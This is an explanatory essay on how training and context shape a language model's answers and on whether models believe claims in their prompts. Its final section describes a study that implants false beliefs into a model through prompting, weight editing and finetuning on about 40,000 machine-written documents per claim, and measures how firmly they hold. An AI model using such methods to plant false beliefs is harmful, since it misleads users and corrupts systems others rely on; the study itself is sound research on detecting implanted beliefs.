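# Whether language models know or believe what is in their context, and whether they can hold information back

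## How training and context reach a model's answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write a reply to the user's question, piece by piece. The reply depends on the information that training left in the model's internal numbers and on the text the model receives at the time, including the question, any attached documents and the instructions of whoever built the product.

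Suppose a model's context contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1934". The model can repeat the sentence, translate it and draw conclusions from it. People disagree about whether the model believes the sentence, and about whether it could still write what it would have written without it. Both questions depend partly on how text influences a model's answer.

### Tokens, weights and attention

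A model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "To be or not to", after which a model may well give "be" the highest probability.

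A language model computes its answer with a network of simple units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's text predictions. Pretraining does this on a corpus that often contains trillions of words. Posttraining then uses sample conversations and human rankings of replies to train the model to answer questions rather than just continue text. After that, the weights stay fixed while the model answers questions. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for the information a model can produce from its weights without relevant text in its context.

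The context is all the text a model can attend to when it produces the next token, including instructions, documents, the conversation and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for Claude developers, calls this a "working memory" and contrasts it with the training data. The context can hold a million tokens on Anthropic's larger current models.

Most language models are transformers, a design introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) had 96 layers. Each layer first mixes information between tokens, in a step called attention, and then transforms each vector separately. Attention is the only step in which one token's vector can come to depend on another's (*KV Cache Compression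 Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, 2026). A document can therefore affect a given word only through attention.

For every token, attention computes three further vectors, the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what the token has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The layer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying query and key together, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Token j's share in the update of token i is

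aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. The layer then adds up the values in those proportions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this is how the vector for "it" can take on information from "class".

### Why order matters

In a model that generates text, the sum in that formula covers only the token itself and the tokens before it. A causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its share exactly zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the mask is needed because later words do not exist yet when the model writes a word, and training has to reproduce that condition.

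A token's vectors therefore stay the same at every layer, whatever tokens come later. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this under the name "causal prefix invariance". The proof starts at the first layer, where attention gives later tokens no influence on earlier ones and the remaining steps process each token separately. The second layer therefore receives unchanged vectors for the earlier tokens, and the same reasoning applies there and at every layer above.

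The keys and values of past tokens never change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. It fills the cache from the prompt in one pass, then adds one entry per layer for each new token. People sometimes call the cache the model's memory, which is fair, but the text and the weights fully determine its contents. If the cache is deleted, running the same text through the same model recreates it.

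A document that arrives in the middle of a conversation can affect only the text written after it. The attention mask determines which later positions can receive information from the document, while the model's weights and the text determine what information they receive.

The mask has measurable effects. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage, in two orders. The models averaged 69.3% correct when the passage came first. They averaged 54.5% when the question and answer options came first and the passage last, which was hardly better than with no passage. The models could still repeat the options accurately, so a failure to recall them doesn't explain the drop. Unfamiliarity with the order doesn't fully explain it either, since five worked examples in the same order raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

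The models did worse with the options first because they processed the options before seeing the passage. The final answer token could attend to the passage, but it had to match the passage against options whose vectors contained no information from it. When Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose by 8.2 points. Models without a causal mask showed almost no gap between the two orders. The 21 models were small, with at most 9 billion weights, and letting a model reason in writing before it answers shrinks the gap a good deal, so the size of the effect may differ in the best current systems. If those systems use a causal mask, they still can't use the passage when processing options that come before it.

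*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a cruder test. Every prompt was sent twice in a row, so that the model could use the whole first copy when processing the second. This helped significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and hurt in none. A small Gemini model's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops had no effect.

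In diffusion language models, which fill in text in any order, tokens can attend in both directions. *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains that every token's keys and values then depend on the entire sequence and change whenever a new token appears. The argument from order therefore holds for ordinary left-to-right models but not for these.

### What the context adds to the weights

A model can pick up a task from its context without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, calls this in-context learning. The prompt describes a task, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples were other questions with their answers,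 so they almost certainly did not supply the missing facts. More plausibly, they improved the model's use of facts already in its weights. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition, and in that case the word's meaning came only from the context. The paper deliberately leaves open whether the model learns something new in such cases or recognizes a pattern from training.

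Retrieval-augmented generation puts facts into the context on purpose. A search step finds documents that bear on the question, and the software places them in the context before the model answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the first system of that name from a model with 400 million weights and a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. The system joined each retrieved passage to the question and combined the results:

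p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the top few passages. The search step supplies the first factor. The second comes from the language model, whose weights are at work in every term. On one standard set of questions the system scored 44.5%, against 34.5% for a far larger model that had to answer closed-book, meaning from its weights alone.

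Language models draw on both training and context, even within a sentence. When a system built by Lewis and colleagues wrote about Hemingway, the choice of retrieved passage mattered for the first word of a title such as *The Sun Also Rises* but made little difference after that. Given only the words "The Sun" and no passage, the same kind of model completed the title. The system also answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

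When a model answers correctly with a document in its context, the answer may not have come from the document. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that models often ignore a document that conflicts with what they learned in training. She concludes that when and how models use documents is still poorly understood.

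### One question, three arrangements

Suppose a user wants to know when a bridge opened. Many web pages in the model's training data gave 1931, and its weights favor that year. But the user has an engineer's report that gives 1934.

The context holds the report, then the question, then the answer. The model processes the report before the question, so the report's vectors are the same whatever the user asks. It can draw on the report when it processes the question, and on both when it writes the answer. The model uses its weights at every step. It may write 1934, write 1931, or mention both, and this mechanism does not determine which. With the report in the context, the user cannot be sure that the answer is independent of it.

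**The user attaches the report and adds "do not look yet".** The user asks the question, attaches the report, and tells the model to give its own view before looking. With a person and a sealed envelope this would be a sensible request. Here the software has usually put the report's full text into the context already, and its keys and values are in the cache before the model writes a word. (Some products store an attachment as a file that the model has to open. In that case the report stays out of the context until it does.)

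The instruction is more text and does not change the attention mask. An exponential is never zero, so by the formula above every token of the report gets some share of the attention at every token of the answer. Some variants of attention can assign a share of exactly zero, including one that *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyzes, but the computed scores still determine which tokens get zero. A user's request could affect those scores only indirectly.

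The instruction may still work. A share can be too small to matter, and posttraining teaches models to follow instructions, so the words "do not look yet" may well change what the model does with the report. But if the model writes 1931, one reply is not enough to tell whether the report made no difference or the model used it to work out what an answer without it would look like. The report's influence can be measured by comparing many replies written with the report in context to many replies to the same question without it.

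**The model fetches the report after a first answer.** The user asks the question and the model writes "1931". It then makes a tool call, which is text in a set format that requests an action from the surrounding software, in this case fetching the report. According to Anthropic's guide, the model's output ends with the request, the software appends the result to the context, and the model runs again over everything so far. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* calls each round a step, and the whole exchange from the user's message to the final reply a turn.

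This time the first answer cannot depend on the report's text, whether or not the model cooperates. The second answer can draw on the question, the report, the weights and the first answer, which is now in the context and may influence it. But the first answer could still reflect the report's contents. If the report was online before training, its contents may already be in the weights. If the user's question mentioned "the report that corrects the usual date", that hint could shape the first answer. The model also has to answer before it searches, or the report will precede every answer it gives.

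### Reasoning that the user does not see

Many current models write out their reasoning before the visible reply. OpenAI says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it does not show the raw text to developers. Anthropic hides the reasoning by default on its recent models. Whether or not it is hidden, the reasoning is text in the context, so it takes up space, later tokens can attend to it, and the causal mask applies to it. When a user attaches the report with "do not look yet", the report comes before the hidden reasoning as well as the reply, so the reasoning can discuss 1934 at length even if the reply never mentions it.

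Systems handle this text differently afterwards. The weights store nothing about a conversation, so Anthropic has developers send the system prompt, the earlier messages and the reasoning back with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives an example in which a developer asks for a joke and then asks the model to "explain why this is funny". The second request makes sense only because it includes a reference to the first response. Anything the software leaves out is missing from the model's next context.

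In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* told developers that the system automatically stripped a model's reasoning from earlier turns, and in June 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models* still described the same practice. The defaults have since changed. Anthropic now keeps earlier reasoning on Claude Opus from version 4.5 and Claude Sonnet from version 4.6, among others, and strips it on older models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep it where it is available, while earlier ones drop it unless a tool call is still in progress. If a model picks a number in its hidden reasoning and leaves it out of the reply, the model has no record of that number on the next turn if the system strips the reasoning.

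Deleting a document from a conversation can leave some of its information behind in text the model wrote after reading it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* advises developers who remove a secret from a conversation to also remove all the hidden reasoning that came after it. Once the secret is deleted, the software has to recompute the keys and values of everything that followed, so the model can no longer draw on the secret directly, but any later text that repeats it remains. If the model wrote "so the date is 1934" while a report was in the context, that sentence still contains the date after the report is deleted.

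The mechanism shows what a model can use at each point, but it leaves two questions open. The first is whether a model with the engineer's report in its context knows or believes that the bridge opened in 1934, or merely has the sentence available to use. The second is whether the model can hold the date back, so that the report in its context has no influence on what it writes until a later step.

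## What would count as believing a sentence in the prompt

A belief relates a believer to a claim that can be true or false, such as the claim that it is hot outside. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes them as the central way people interpret and explain one another, and thinks they will probably be central for AI too. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief, and their disagreement affects whether a model can be said to believe a sentence it has only just read.

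### Three accounts of belief

On the representational account, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a system believes that p if it has an internal state that represents p and plays the causal role of a belief, which is to guide inference and, together with desires, action. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) states roughly this condition. A visitor who believes that a museum is at the harbor has an internal state with that content, which leads her to turn left at the station and to infer that the museum is near the water. Storing the content is not enough for belief, because she could also store it as something she hopes or imagines.

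On the dispositional account, a system believes that p if it is disposed to behave as if p were true, and no particular inner state is required. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's version, on which to believe that p is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if p and one's other beliefs were true. The definition includes desires because people with the same belief can act differently. A museum lover who believes there is a museum at the harbor goes there, while a bored teenager who believes it stays away.

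Interpretationism, the view of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, starts from an observer who wants to predict the system. In a recent version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This view is close to the dispositional account. The main difference is that the observer attributes a whole set of beliefs and desires at once, and the set is right if it predicts the system's actions well enough.

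Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the interpretationist condition to define "quasi-belief", without accepting it as a definition of belief. A system quasi-believes that p if an observer can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes p. This leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, so people can discuss what a model quasi-believes about a museum without first settling what minds are. A system that behaves too erratically to interpret has no quasi-beliefs, but Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have many. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this only postpones the problem, because philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one.

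### A museum that moved

Suppose a model's training data placed the fictional Pellam Museum on Mill Street, but its prompt contains the sentence "The Pellam Museum moved to the harbor last month." A user asks how to get there, and the model gives directions to the harbor.

On the dispositional account, those directions are some evidence of belief, but a belief should also affect the model's other replies. If a user plans to visit the museum and then have lunch on Mill Street, the model should point out that the two are no longer close together. If it says they are close, it takes the move into account only when someone asks for directions.

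The model may believe that the museum has moved and want to help, or it may just repeat whatever address appears in the prompt. Both hypotheses predict that it will give directions to the harbor. To choose between them, an interpretationist needs questions to which they predict different answers, such as the one about lunch.

Applying the representational account requires examining the model's internal states. The model's vectors for the sentence certainly carry information about it, since the model can repeat it. But this shows at most that the model has a state with the right content. The state must also function as a belief, and the directions are evidence that it does only if the state helped to produce them in the right way.

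The same sentence could instead appear in a novel that the user has pasted into the prompt. A good model will answer "the harbor" to a question about the plot and "Mill Street" to a visitor in the real town. It is not disposed to behave as if the museum had really moved, so on the best interpretation it has a belief about the novel. On the representational account, the model has a state with the same content in a different role, much like a person imagining something. If the model sends the real visitor to the harbor, and its other answers are consistent with this, it has acquired a false belief from fiction.

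The prompt might instead read "My neighbor says the Pellam Museum moved to the harbor last month." It would then be natural to say that the model believes the neighbor said so and has some degree of confidence in the claim itself. A model with moderate confidence might give both addresses or suggest a phone call. The original case is closer to this one than it looks, because somebody wrote that prompt too, and even a sentence with no label is somebody's claim.

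Finally, suppose that two lines later the prompt reads "Correction: the museum is still on Mill Street." Because of the causal mask, the correction doesn't change the model's internal states for the original sentence. If those states were enough for belief, the model would still believe that the museum had moved, whatever it read next. A defender of the representational account therefore has to look at what the model computes when it answers, after both sentences. The other two accounts are based on the answers themselves, so on those accounts a model that reliably sends people to Mill Street believes the correction. If it gives one address in some replies and the other in the rest, attributing either belief to it doesn't predict its replies well.

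On all of these accounts, a model can have a sentence in its context without believing it. The words about the harbor are there in all four versions, and what the model believes, if anything, depends on what it does with them. Researchers have measured "belief depth", meaning how widely models use such claims and how well the claims hold up when challenged.

### Four criteria for a belief inside the model

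In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) turn the representational account into something engineers can check. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism by which a model tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to write. They look inside the model because the usual outside methods work badly. An economist can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering bets for money, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. Researchers can, however, read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain.

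The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that predicts whether a model treats a sentence as true. The probe receives only the numbers the model computes while processing the sentence, not the sentence itself. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for anything a probe finds, and each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. People attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs would not explain that. But accuracy alone proves little. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on plain sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, so the probes had found something other than truth.

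Coherence requires a sentence and its paraphrase to get the same value, and a sentence and its negation to get opposite values. The method should also work for combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true. But other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are about as coherent as truth.

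Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that current models don't meet this requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern that marks truth can differ between positive and negative statements, even when both are about cities.

The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation as a believer would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. Researchers could alter the model's internal state so that it represents "75 is bigger than 50" as false. If the model then recommends the $75 player on the grounds that it is cheaper, it was using that state.

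Use is the easiest requirement for a claim from the prompt to meet. If researchers edit the model's state for "the museum is at the harbor" toward falsity and its directions go back to Mill Street, the model was relying on the claim. Coherence is harder, because the model should also treat "The museum is no longer on Mill Street" as true, along with the combination of the new address and any fact it already had. The sentence in the prompt has to override every fact in the weights that depended on the old address, and there may be many.

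Accuracy and uniformity are tests of a whole scheme of representation, so a single claim cannot pass or fail them. Researchers can instead test whether a probe trained on ordinary facts also classifies the museum sentence as true, with no further adjustment, even if the sentence is false. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness would be the more appealing standard philosophically, since whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into having terrible beliefs. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test and better at explaining success, but suggest that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially made data. It seems to suit prompts as well, because a model can reasonably believe a plausible but false notice about a museum, and a test that counts only true answers would mark that belief as a mistake.

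Prompted claims also raise a version of the problem that caused Azaria and Mitchell's probes to fail. A probe might detect that the prompt contains a sentence rather than that the model takes it to be true. In the plain museum case, both are true. In the novel, neighbor and correction cases, the sentence is present but the model has reason not to accept it, or not to accept it fully. A probe that gives the same reading in all four cases is probably detecting only that the sentence is present.

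### Whether attributed beliefs predict behavior

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist condition directly by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models read a patient's medical and demographic details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players hide their roles, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

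Each model answered 16 separate prompts about each case. It gave a probability in one, chose from ranges or phrases such as "somewhat likely" in two, and made a decision in the other 13. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, a model might decide whether to screen a patient under a rule to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, whether to screen given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and whether to take a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise. These three choices are equivalent for anyone who maximizes expected value.

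Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. They read z as the model's degree of belief. For each decision j, the chance of a yes had to follow the rule

logit Pr(yes to j) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. A higher z always makes a yes more likely. The number α sets how much belief it takes to tip the decision, and β sets how sharply it tips. The rule has to be simple, because one number can encode any behavior at all if the rules for decoding it are complicated enough.

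In the main test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number z for new cases from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, where chance would give 50%, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on two of the three areas, or two of the three ways of posing a decision, and tested it on the third. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not improve the predictions.

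Capable models could also report the probability fairly well. When the best of them were asked for it directly, their answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined. Small models often needed more confidence to take a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision, but this difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

An interpretationist should take this as good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief, at least about questions of this kind. Others need not accept that conclusion. Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything, and they did not look for the internal state that the representational account requires. They also tested only single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

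The results are encouraging for the museum case, but indirect. The models formed these apparent beliefs about a patient they had only just read about in the prompt. However, no prompt stated whether the patient was ill, so the models had to estimate that from the patient's details and what they had learned about kidney disease in training. The study shows that reading a text can put a capable model into a state that works like a degree of belief, but not that a model accepts a sentence because a text asserts it.

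### Two skeptical arguments

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls people "inflationists" if they think at least some everyday talk of models' mental states is warranted, and calls their opponents "deflationists." *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) is a well-known paper on the skeptical side, and its argument about belief runs roughly as follows.

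1. A bare model, meaning the architecture and the trained weights, only computes which words are likely to come next.
2. To have beliefs, a system must be able to tell truth from falsehood, which involves checking its words against something outside them and revising them in the light of what it finds.
3. Computing likely next words does not provide that ability.
4. So a bare model has no beliefs.

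Shanahan points out that a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" the same way it completes a sentence about Frodo Baggins with "the Shire". The difference between fact and fiction matters to readers, but it doesn't change how the model produces the answer. By this reasoning, putting the museum in a novel only changes which words are likely to follow.

Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot, as distinct from the language model inside it, has beliefs. For a simple chatbot his answer is still no, because it cannot look at the world, consult other people or argue a point through as humans do. He leaves open whether some other system built on a language model could have beliefs.

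Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth along the way. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein support this with an experiment on Othello, a board game. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. A probe of the model's internal states classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The model also played just as well from one of the four possible opening moves when the researchers left every game with that opening out of its training data.

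So predicting text can produce internal states that track something beyond the text itself, which casts serious doubt on the third step. The board is an easy case, though, because the moves completely determine it, whereas what people write about a town does not determine where its museum is.

Models can also now meet the demand for outside checks more easily. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that open files, browse the web, run tests on their own code and change their plans when the tests fail. An assistant that can visit the museum's website can check the prompt against it. Shanahan foresaw part of this and wrote that talk of belief becomes more compelling for a system that consults such sources, but he warned that the system is still very unlike a person who shares a world with other speakers. The argument is therefore strongest against a model that has only the prompt.

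Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, attack from another side.

1. What someone writes has a literal meaning only if the writer has suitable intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.
3. So what they write has no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the claim about intentions with ambiguous sentences. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends. Any string of letters could mean countless things, and a speaker's intentions help determine which language and conventions apply. They argue that training gives models information only about which tokens go together, and that models have no memories of places or anything else for their words to express.

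The conclusion about meaning would not by itself rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. The sentences may have no meaning when that person says them, but the person still has beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for denying that models have intentions are a stronger objection to belief, since a system with no memories about a museum could hardly have beliefs about it.

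Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject the claim that meaning needs such intentions. They imagine Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until she reads on a bad website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him, and a model's training text comes from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark. That person has picked up the word without its reference, because borrowing the reference takes an intention to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention would have to be very slight, which leaves open whether a model could have even that. Steffen Koch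 uses the causal theory of reference to make a related case for names, and Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial.

When the word "bat" enters a language model, its vector is the same whatever the word means, but after attention the vector can differ depending on whether caves or cricket came up earlier. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are therefore mistaken, as their claim stands, when they deny models intentions partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whatever it means. They also argue that any set of vectors allows many interpretations, and that argument applies to contextual vectors too. But the same could be said of signals in a brain, so it is not a special reason to doubt models.

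Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's output, so a user could still rely on the directions even if their argument succeeds. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that such output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a kind of make-believe. On this view too, a user who joins in the make-believe and follows the directions would reach the harbor.

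### Who would hold the belief

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious objection may be that a small change in wording can change a model's behavior a great deal, so no single set of beliefs and desires seems to fit the model. One of their replies is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

Chalmers considers whether people talk to the model itself, the hardware that runs it, the virtual copies that a company's servers maintain, or the thread of a single conversation. He concludes that they talk to virtual entities tied to conversation threads.

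If the trained model is the believer, it does not believe that the museum has moved. The same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. One prompt places the museum at the harbor, another describes it burning down in March, and most do not mention it. A believer that held every claim in every prompt would hold contradictory beliefs. In all these conversations, the model has a disposition to answer "the harbor" if its context contains the notice. That disposition is not yet a belief, just as a trusting person does not already believe news they would accept if someone told them.

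Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities a model gives depend on both the model and the individual conversation. They had two models write five separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability five times after each. About half the variation within a case depended on which line of reasoning came before the question. Answers from one line of reasoning helped predict answers from another, but answers from the same line were usually better predictors. So, by this measure, a model can end up with different beliefs in two conversations that start from the same weights and the same prompt, because of the text it wrote after the prompt.

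A third view locates the belief in a character, such as the helpful assistant that the user seems to be talking to. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend this view on interpretationist grounds. They compare the assistant with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Physics explains everything the ball does, so attributing a mind to it adds nothing to the explanation. But an assistant replies, and two users who make the same guess about what it will do next can both be wrong. Attributing beliefs and desires to the assistant lets us predict its replies far more efficiently than calculating them from the hardware.

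Keeling and Street argue against attributing those beliefs to the underlying model, as an actor playing the part, because several models, or several copies of one model, may produce a single conversation. They also cite early evidence that models trained as assistants, when used outside a dialogue, write text that makes little sense as the product of a mind.

Jonathan Birch concludes that the lasting companion is an illusion, because companies may run one reply in a data center in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, connected only by the text of the conversation. Keeling and Street think that text is a sufficient connection. In their view, if a user scolds the assistant for being condescending and it is more careful afterwards, an earlier state has shaped a later one in the way that matters, even if different machines produced the replies.

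It can matter whether the believer is the thread or the character. Suppose the user asks the assistant to play a tour guide who has not heard about the move. The guide sends visitors to Mill Street, and when the game ends the assistant again says the museum is at the harbor. If the thread is the believer, it seems to believe two incompatible things. On the character view, the assistant believes that the museum has moved, and the guide probably believes nothing. Keeling and Street deny that the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons have minds, because the players' minds already explain everything the characters do. The assistant is to the guide roughly what a player is to a character.

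Whether something that lasts only as long as the conversation can count as a belief also depends on which believer we mean. Goldstein and Levinstein count it against today's agents that they start each session from nothing and so build up no stable set of beliefs. That is a fair objection to the trained model, which existed before the conversation and keeps nothing from it. It has less force against an agent that exists only for the conversation, since that agent can hold a belief about the museum from when it reads the notice until it ends. People also forget things they believed an hour ago. Herrmann and Levinstein say that what a model learns from a prompt may be a short-term update to its beliefs, and they leave open how stable beliefs have to be over time.

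By one standard, the claim in the prompt is a better candidate for belief than what the model has stored in its weights. Grace Helton argues that a state counts as a belief only if the believer can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Information in a model's fixed weights, such as the old address, fails this test. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the states a model forms as it reads do change with the evidence, and that these could be beliefs even if the contents of the weights are not. If the model stops accepting the claim about the harbor when it reads the correction, the state it formed about the move passes Helton's test.

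On the character view, a belief can outlast the conversation. If the software saves a note of the museum's new address and puts it into the next conversation, an assistant with the same habits could count as the same character. A single address is not much to carry over, so whether it does count depends on how much else carries over too.

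## How firmly models hold claims they have read

Someone who has read that cakes should bake at 450°F may repeat the figure in conversation and still set the oven to 350°F. To test whether a language model does something similar, researchers give it a false claim and check how much of its other behavior changes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures belief depth by how closely a model's treatment of an implanted claim matches its treatment of facts it learned in pretraining. The paper tests whether the model uses the claim in tasks that are only indirectly about it (generality), whether it keeps to the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its internal states for the claim resemble those for statements it already treated as true.

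### How the tests work

The tests of generality never mention the claim. A model given the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. A second model then judges whether each answer fits the real world or a world where the claim is true, and unclear answers don't count.

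Slocum and colleagues test robustness by challenging the model in several ways. They add a system prompt telling it that it was "just finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense and first principles. They ask it to find what is false in a passage that contains the claim. They also have a second model spend four turns pointing out contradictions that the claim leads to.

The internal test uses a probe trained on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions. The probe classifies both the false claim and the fact it replaced. The claim passes only if the probe classifies it as true and the fact as false.

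The 24 claims varied in plausibility. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, and others gave a false version of an earlier event. "Subtle" falsehoods sounded plausible to a non-expert, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. "Egregious" ones contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Every claim came with several paragraphs of background, because a falsehood alone leaves its consequences unclear. If gravity followed a different law, for instance, the length of the year might change too.

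### Prompting, editing and training

Slocum and colleagues used three methods to implant each claim in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One method was prompting. They had Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Another was editing with AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new object, for example linking "the best temperature for baking cakes" to "450°F". AlphaEdit handles only simple sentences, so they split each background text into many small edits.

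The third method was synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes documents that take the claim for granted, such as news stories, textbook pages and academic papers, and the target model then trains on them. For each claim, the target model trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim.

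Prompted claims generalized well. Both prompted and trained models used the claims in practical tasks and in estimates several steps removed from them, although the egregious claims had less effect. Editing generalized poorly, as the edited model often picked up one aspect of a claim without connecting it to the others, and making more edits did not reliably help.

When challenged, models trained on the false claims held them more firmly than models that were only prompted with them. The system prompt about finetuning substantially lowered the prompted model's agreement with the claims but only slightly lowered the trained models'. In the debate, prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas trained models argued back and cited details from the invented background. Slocum and colleagues also had a trained reasoning model think for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, which made almost no difference.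 The model switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. Models held egregious claims less firmly, even after training. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

Prompting worked nearly as well on the ordinary probe as it had on generality. The probe classified most prompted falsehoods, apart from the egregious ones, as true and the facts they contradicted as false. Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and tested whether probes trained on 59 of the 60 topics could classify the remaining one. This amounts to searching for any consistent internal difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. The probes identified most of the false claims. They missed only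 the most plausible ones implanted by training: all those about events after the model's data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

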